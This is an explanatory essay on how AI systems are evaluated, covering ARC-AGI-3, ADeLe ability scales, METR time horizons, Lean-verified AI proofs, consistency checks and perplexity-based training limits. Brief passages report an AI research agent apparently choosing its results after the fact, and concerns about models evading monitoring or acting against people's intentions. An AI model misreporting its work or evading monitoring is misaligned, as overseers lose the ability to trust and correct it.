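ARC requires no language, and its designers leave out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". But the games are designed for players who can see squares of one colour as an object, expect things to fall or bounce, and recognise that some objects pursue goals. A system that had never dealt with space or movement would start at a disadvantage, even if it learned quickly.

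Human performance also determines which games are included. Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers must revise it if fewer than two complete it. A game that machines mastered quickly but people found baffling would therefore be left out. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a similar rule for ARC-AGI-2, in which at least two people had to solve every puzzle. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that one person could solve them all. The human baseline for a level also excludes everyone who failed it. Someone who matched the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gave up would score 40%.

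The choice of what to count affects the comparison too. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, but not the computation between them or the cost. Measured by cost, people were much more efficient than GPT-6 Astra, whose 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The people received about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they completed it.

The scores also leave out experience from before the test, although Chollet's formula includes what a system already knew. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that leading models had seen a lot of material resembling the first two versions of the test. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. The foundation kept 110 of the 135 new games private and made them different in kind from the public ones. This prevents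 a model from memorising the private games, but developers can still build thousands of their own for it to practise on. The scores show that the best models can now learn unfamiliar games of this type in fewer actions than most people need, but they don't show how much practice made that possible.

### Rating what each question demands

Universal intelligence and ARC each give a system a single score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives it 18 scores, and rates every test question on the same 18 scales. The collection of rated questions is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Hernández-Orallo is one of the senior researchers on the project, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

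Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, which can make it harder without requiring more of any ability. For example, ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get right than one, but they don't require better arithmetic. The researchers also record how hard it is to guess the answer.

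Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that describes every level from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example questions for each. In the classic false-belief story, Sally puts her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader is asked where Sally will look for it. That question might be level 4 for modelling minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers took 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate each one on the 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. To check the rubrics, they asked five people to rate a sample. The five agreed fairly well, and their consensus had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's ratings.

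They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To find a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions for which no other demand was higher than that one, and plotted how often the model succeeded at each level. They fitted a curve of this general form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − demand)))

Here s sets how steeply the curve falls. When the demand equals the ability, the model has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. If s is 1, the formula gives it a 79% chance on a level 3 question and a 33% chance on a level 5 question.

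A model's ability on this scale doesn't depend on the mix of questions, unlike its percentage score. Llama got 62% of those science questions right. If an examiner repeated the level 5 questions hundreds of times, Llama's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Scales like these therefore offer some protection against comparisons whose results depend on which questions the test includes.

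The 18 abilities make up a model's profile. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic and at modelling minds, though only about 300 questions tested the latter. Rating the questions also showed that one existing benchmark, a civil service exam labelled as a test of logical reasoning, demanded considerable ability on most of the other scales too.

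### Why a system fails

Zhou and colleagues show how a profile is used through an example with four scales instead of 18. A system has abilities (1,2,4,2), and a question has demands (0,4,1,0).

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Ability minus demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The system will probably fail because of its second ability. With s at 1, the formula gives a 12% chance of meeting that demand. Comparing averages would suggest the opposite result, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25. The prediction assumes that strength on one scale can't make up for weakness on another. This is reasonable if the third scale is logic and the second is knowledge of chemistry, but less so if a good reasoner could work out the missing fact.

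The table also shows that reducing the second demand to 1 would make success likely. Raising the second ability to 4 would only make the odds about even, because an ability of 4 means a 50% chance of success at level 4.

### Predicting success on new questions

For their main predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical model, called an assessor, for each language model, rather than subtracting demands from abilities. They trained each assessor on its language model's past successes and failures, using only each question's 18 ratings and how hard the answer was to guess.

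They compared it with two other assessors that worked from the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to predict success. The table gives the average AUC (0.5 is guessing), weighted towards the more accurate language models.

| Questions to predict | Assessor using ratings | Assessor using word embeddings | Assessor based on Llama |
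|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, assessors using the ratings did no better than the Llama assessor, but each took 4 seconds to train on a laptop, while the Llama assessor took 300 hours on a specialised chip. They did better on unfamiliar material. Their probabilities were also more trustworthy, differing from the real success rates on unfamiliar benchmarks by an average of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 12.1 for the Llama assessor.

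The advantage was smallest for some of the strongest models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings predicted o1's results with an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.704 for the Llama assessor. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because ADeLe has very few extremely hard questions. If so, the problem will be worse for current models, which are much stronger than o1.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. The closest figure in the 2025 version of the paper is GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. An AUC is not the share of predictions that are correct, so there is reason to be careful with the 88%. Even an accuracy of 88% would need comparing with a simple baseline. Predicting that o1 always succeeds would be right 84% of the time, because o1 answered 84% of the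 questions correctly.

Success depends on a system's tendencies as well as its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tendencies, which can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose a system has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15, but a very cautious system will take the $10 and a reckless one will try for the $500. The paper's formula therefore gives a high chance of success only when the tendency falls within a certain range. Predictions based on both abilities and tendencies were better than those based on either alone.

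### Does a human yardstick survive in ADeLe?

ADeLe's categories are partly human. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues trace the cognitive ones to research on human intelligence, animal cognition and AI. They acknowledge that any list of categories reflects a culture, partly because people have to understand it. They left out some human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, because these explain little about AI systems. But ADeLe has no scale for predicting the next token, or for finding patterns in photographs that are too faint for people to see.

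The levels depend less directly on people, because a rater places a question by comparing it with the descriptions and examples in the rubric, without needing to know how many people can answer it. However, people chose the examples and judged whether the ratings made sense. One scale explicitly uses human time, making the amount of work in a question proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Another measures the everyday knowledge that most people in a society pick up. The questions came from existing benchmarks, including admissions tests for law and business schools.

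A purely statistical method would derive the categories from the models' results. This is closer to the tests designed for AI from the start that Sühr and colleagues call for. But the categories would depend on which models are tested. One study of language models found three underlying factors, which its researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another soon afterwards found a single general factor. ADeLe's scales stay the same when new models appear, because the rubrics define them in advance.

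Human categories could still describe machines badly. We can test this by checking whether a model's success falls as the rated demand rises. It does on most of ADeLe's scales, but on some, such as knowledge of the social sciences, success changes fairly little with demand, so the rated level is less useful for predicting whether a model will succeed. The two extra scales can also capture differences that would puzzle a human examiner. For instance, the scale for unusual questions could account for GPT-4's trouble with uncommon cipher shifts.

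The top of the scales is a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues plan a second set of rubrics from level 5 to "10 or above". Whoever writes them will have to describe how a level 8 question differs from a level 9 one, perhaps in subjects where no person can answer either.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explicitly measures them against people. It asks skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time, though the model may finish much sooner. In March 2025, METR estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

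METR and ADeLe both fit a falling curve to success rates and report the point where it crosses 50%. METR plots success against a single scale, the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. ADeLe uses 18 scales, one of which measures nearly the same quantity, but the researchers treat that quantity as something to separate from ability.

A model's horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time. A longer horizon doesn't by itself show whether a model has become more reliable or learned to do something new. Suppose a task consists of equally easy steps, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. It will complete about half of all tasks with 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). If its error rate halves to 0.5%, it will complete about half of all tasks with 138 steps. Its horizon has doubled, though it can't do any single step that it couldn't do before. This is still an improvement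 for anyone who wants to hand over a long job.

The time a task takes humans also depends on who does it. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in the same software. A model's time horizon could therefore be much longer when measured against contractors than against maintainers.

### The case for a human anchor

The best argument for such yardsticks is that people have to use the results. An employer who learns that a system completes half the software tasks that take an engineer 50 minutes has some idea which jobs to try it on and how carefully to check its work, but wouldn't know what to do with a universal intelligence score of 0.0009. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that an explanation of a system's behaviour must use abilities that mean something to people. A profile of 18 unnamed statistical factors might predict success just as well,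 but a hospital couldn't use it to understand why a system keeps failing.

Human time can be a unit for measuring machines that don't resemble people, just as horsepower is a unit for engines that don't resemble horses. But horsepower converts exactly into watts, so two engines rank the same in either unit, while human time has no such conversion. One task may be trivial for a model and another impossible, even if both take a person an hour.

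METR found that models' success fell fairly steadily as the time people needed for a task increased, so human time is a reasonable scale for its software tasks. It would be a poor scale for a mixture of arithmetic and mazes, because in the multiple-solution puzzles arithmetic was harder than mazes for people but easier for models. It couldn't measure some abilities, such as telling men's retinas from women's, because people can't do the task in any amount of time.

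## How can answers be graded when no human answer serves as the standard?

When a network told men's retinas from women's, the patients' records supplied the right answers. Many problems have no such records. An examiner can still have a program check some answers, find errors by looking for answers that contradict one another, or ask for predictions and wait to see whether they come true.

### Checking a proof that nobody has found

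One problem that had gone unsolved since the late 1970s concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A grid with n rows has n! such products to add or subtract, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 rows. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand operations for a grid of that size. VP ≠ VNP is, in effect, the conjecture that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

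In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture on the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the results. In Anthropic's version, any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least about

n^(c × (ln n)^(1/3))

operations, where c is a positive constant. The exponent keeps growing with n, so the total eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power.

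No examiner had a model answer to compare these proofs with. Instead, each came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean grades a proof like this:

1. The author writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. The author writes the proof in the same language, in enough detail that each step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms or something already proved.
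3. Lean applies a fixed set of logical rules to every step, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

The proof checker Lean applies the same strict rules to every step, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson recalls writing in 2019 about an attempted proof of his own conjecture. The proof turned out to be fallacious, and Lean would have rejected it at the faulty step. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an AI system found a proof that Lean accepts.

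However, Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd". Every even number is 1 plus an odd number, as in 100 = 1 + 99, so the statement is true under that definition and Lean would accept the proof. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, makes this point about Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP, which has 73,000 lines of Lean. To check that the theorem is the intended one, a reader can skip most of those lines, but has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on.

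A mismatch can be less obvious than a wrong definition. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the theorem that OpenAI checked in Lean was weaker than the one it had announced. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one, so that comparison relied on judgement, not a mechanical check.

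### When a test with known answers runs out

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, takes the more usual approach of giving models credit for matching answers that the problem writers already know. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

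Tests graded by proof checking have no such ceiling, because there are always unsolved problems. But one solved problem is a poor measure of ability. Burnham (2026) argues in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* that a good benchmark should reveal more than whether AI can do one specific task. A proof of VP ≠ VNP, for example, doesn't show how many other problems the same system tried and failed to solve. A list of unsolved problems chosen in advance would give a success rate. Epoch now has a benchmark of unsolved problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems.

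Even a success rate on unsolved problems would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how difficult each problem is. A problem may have stayed open for decades because it needs a deep new idea, or because few people worked on it.

### Does a correct proof show understanding?

A new proof is in one way better evidence of understanding than a correct exam answer, because the system can't have memorised a whole proof that nobody had written. On the ability account, proving new theorems in many areas of mathematics would be a large part of understanding the subject.

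On the dependence account, the system also has to grasp why the theorem is true, but Lean would accept a proof that a program had found by trying millions of combinations. An examiner could test for this understanding with a what-if question. In some number systems, 1 + 1 = 0, which makes plus and minus the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and has the same shortcut. Any correct proof that the permanent has no shortcut must therefore use the fact that 1 + 1 isn't 0. A system that understands its proof should be able to say where the proof uses this fact and what goes wrong there without it. Lean could confirm that the step fails without the fact, but it couldn't grade the explanation.

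### Tasks that no program can mark

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that tests of whether AI can automate AI research focus too much on easily verified tasks.

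In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents wrote two research papers. Expert reviewers gave one a 2 and the other a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal could. The other thought the agent had chosen its results after the fact. These are errors of reasoning, so the low scores don't just reflect the reviewers' taste.

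METR's tests in November 2026 support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training may explain much of the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when a program can recognise a good result. Developers can therefore train models most heavily on the tasks that are easiest to grade, such as those in mathematics. If this explanation is right, a model's results in mathematics will tend to overestimate how well it does elsewhere.

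These studies are better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to give similar open-ended tasks to successive models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to do this, but they still need people to grade the results.

### Looking for contradictions

Sometimes an examiner can find an error without knowing any of the right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, start from a relation P between questions, and work out a relation Q that the true answers must then satisfy. If f(x) is the system's answer to question x, the system is consistent when

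P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of getting through.

A more demanding check uses Bayes' rule. For any two events A and B,

P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. Suppose a model gives these forecasts:

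| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| A happens | 0.4 |
| B happens | 0.5 |
| A happens, if B does | 0.6 |
| B happens, if A does | 0.3 |

The left side is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the right side is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so at least one of the four forecasts must be wrong, whatever happens later. But the check can't identify which one. Either raising the last forecast from 0.3 to 0.75 or lowering the third from 0.6 to 0.24 would remove the contradiction.

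### Chess programs that disagree with themselves

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People can't say whether a particular rating is right, but even a beginner can see that some changes to a position shouldn't affect the rating. If a player has only one legal move, for instance, making that move can't change who is winning.

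| Change that should make no difference | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

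Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move let White force checkmate.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers found up to nine times as many failures when they used an algorithm to search for contradictory positions instead of picking positions at random. These failures came from boards without pawns, which are rare in serious games, so they are weak evidence of how often Leela blunders in practice.

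### Forecasts that can't all be right

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about events that hadn't happened yet. They checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, and whether rewording a question changed the answer. They also asked about quantities that can only move one way, such as the world record for the 100 metres, which can't get slower. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2.

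| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo: strong contradictions | GPT-4: strong contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent except on Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks might keep exposing errors as models improve. But the Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just 0.04 counts as a strong violation, while the probabilities of an event and its opposite have to miss a total of 1 by more than 0.2. The last row therefore exaggerates how much worse the models did on Bayes' rule.

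In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. People may disagree about who should get bail, but it is hard to defend both decisions.

In 2024 Paleka and others developed this work in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measuring a contradiction by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. By those forecasts, a ticket that pays $1 if the first party wins is worth 60 cents, and so is the same ticket on the second. A trader who sells the model both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The researchers also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate when their forecasts were checked against the results.

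### Why consistency doesn't prove correctness

If answers contradict one another, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can also be wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question can pass three consistency checks without knowing anything. The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, rewording a question doesn't change the answer, and both sides of Bayes' rule, P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A), equal 0.25.

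Another check is whether a forecaster's probabilities add up correctly. If 48 teams enter a World Cup, their chances of winning must total 100%. A forecaster who gives each team a 50% chance fails this check, because the total is 2,400%. But a forecaster who gives each team a 1 in 48 chance can pass without knowing anything about football.

Developers could also train a model to pass particular checks. Fluri and colleagues tried something similar by telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong contradictions between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions on the other checks did not become rarer. The link between consistency and accuracy might therefore weaken if developers trained models for consistency.

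A large contradiction between a system's answers is evidence against understanding in that particular case. On the internal-model account, a system that understands an election has one representation of it and bases all its forecasts on that representation, so they should agree. A model that changes its forecast when someone rewords the question may be using separate mechanisms for the two versions. But people contradict themselves too, and a small difference between two of Leela's ratings may only mean that both are estimates. Consistency is weak evidence for understanding, since the forecaster who always answers 50% passes many consistency checks.

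### Scoring predictions of text

A text supplies its own answer key, because the next token is always there to compare with the prediction. Researchers measure how well a language model predicts text by its perplexity. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^L

L is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, then L = ln 4 ≈ 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

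*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a measure that AI developers could share. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from learning to predict a huge body of data. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's plan for limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2.

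Later that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested perplexity as a measure for limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). But perplexity has no useful human reference point. Even very small models predict tokens better than people do, so machines passed people on this measure years ago. Perplexity can be used to compare how well two models predict tokens, but not to measure how far either exceeds people at anything else.

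OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The annual improvement in perplexity therefore rose from about 2% to about 14%.

### Kaplan's objections

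Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with basing a limit on it. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes these problems.

His first objection is that loss measures only what a model gains from the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and not what it gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 first, even though it is less capable.

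Other evidence supports this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose over time, 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models, so perplexity missed about half of the progress.

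Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make a model's loss look worse without making the model less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a very capable model could never use the letter "Z". Suppose a model with a perplexity of 4 starts giving one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a trillion. Its perplexity rises to about 5.2, even if it can still do nearly everything it could before.

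The third objection is that limiting only the first stage of training would give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into different tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. For example, two models might both give a passage a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰. If one divides it into 100 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(200/100), or 4. If the other divides it into 150, its perplexity is 2^(200/150), or about 2.5, although they predicted the passage equally well. Researchers can avoid this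 problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

### Does better prediction mean better understanding?

Predicting some tokens seems to require understanding. To predict the number at the end of a new arithmetic problem, a model has to work out the answer or have an excellent way of guessing it. But perplexity is an average over all the tokens, and most of them tell us much less about whether a model understands.

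Suppose a 1,000-token passage contains one token that depends on following the argument. A model that starts to follow it might raise its probability for that token from 1% to 90%. The log-perplexity of the passage would fall by ln 90 ÷ 1,000, or only 0.0045. Learning more names, or how OpenAI's programmers lay out their code, could easily lower it by more. A fall in perplexity therefore shows that a model predicts better, but not whether it understands more.

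An examiner could get better evidence of understanding by looking only at the tokens that depend on it, much as Hu and Levy tested grammar with pairs of sentences. But someone has to choose those tokens, and the choice depends on a person's idea of what understanding the passage involves.
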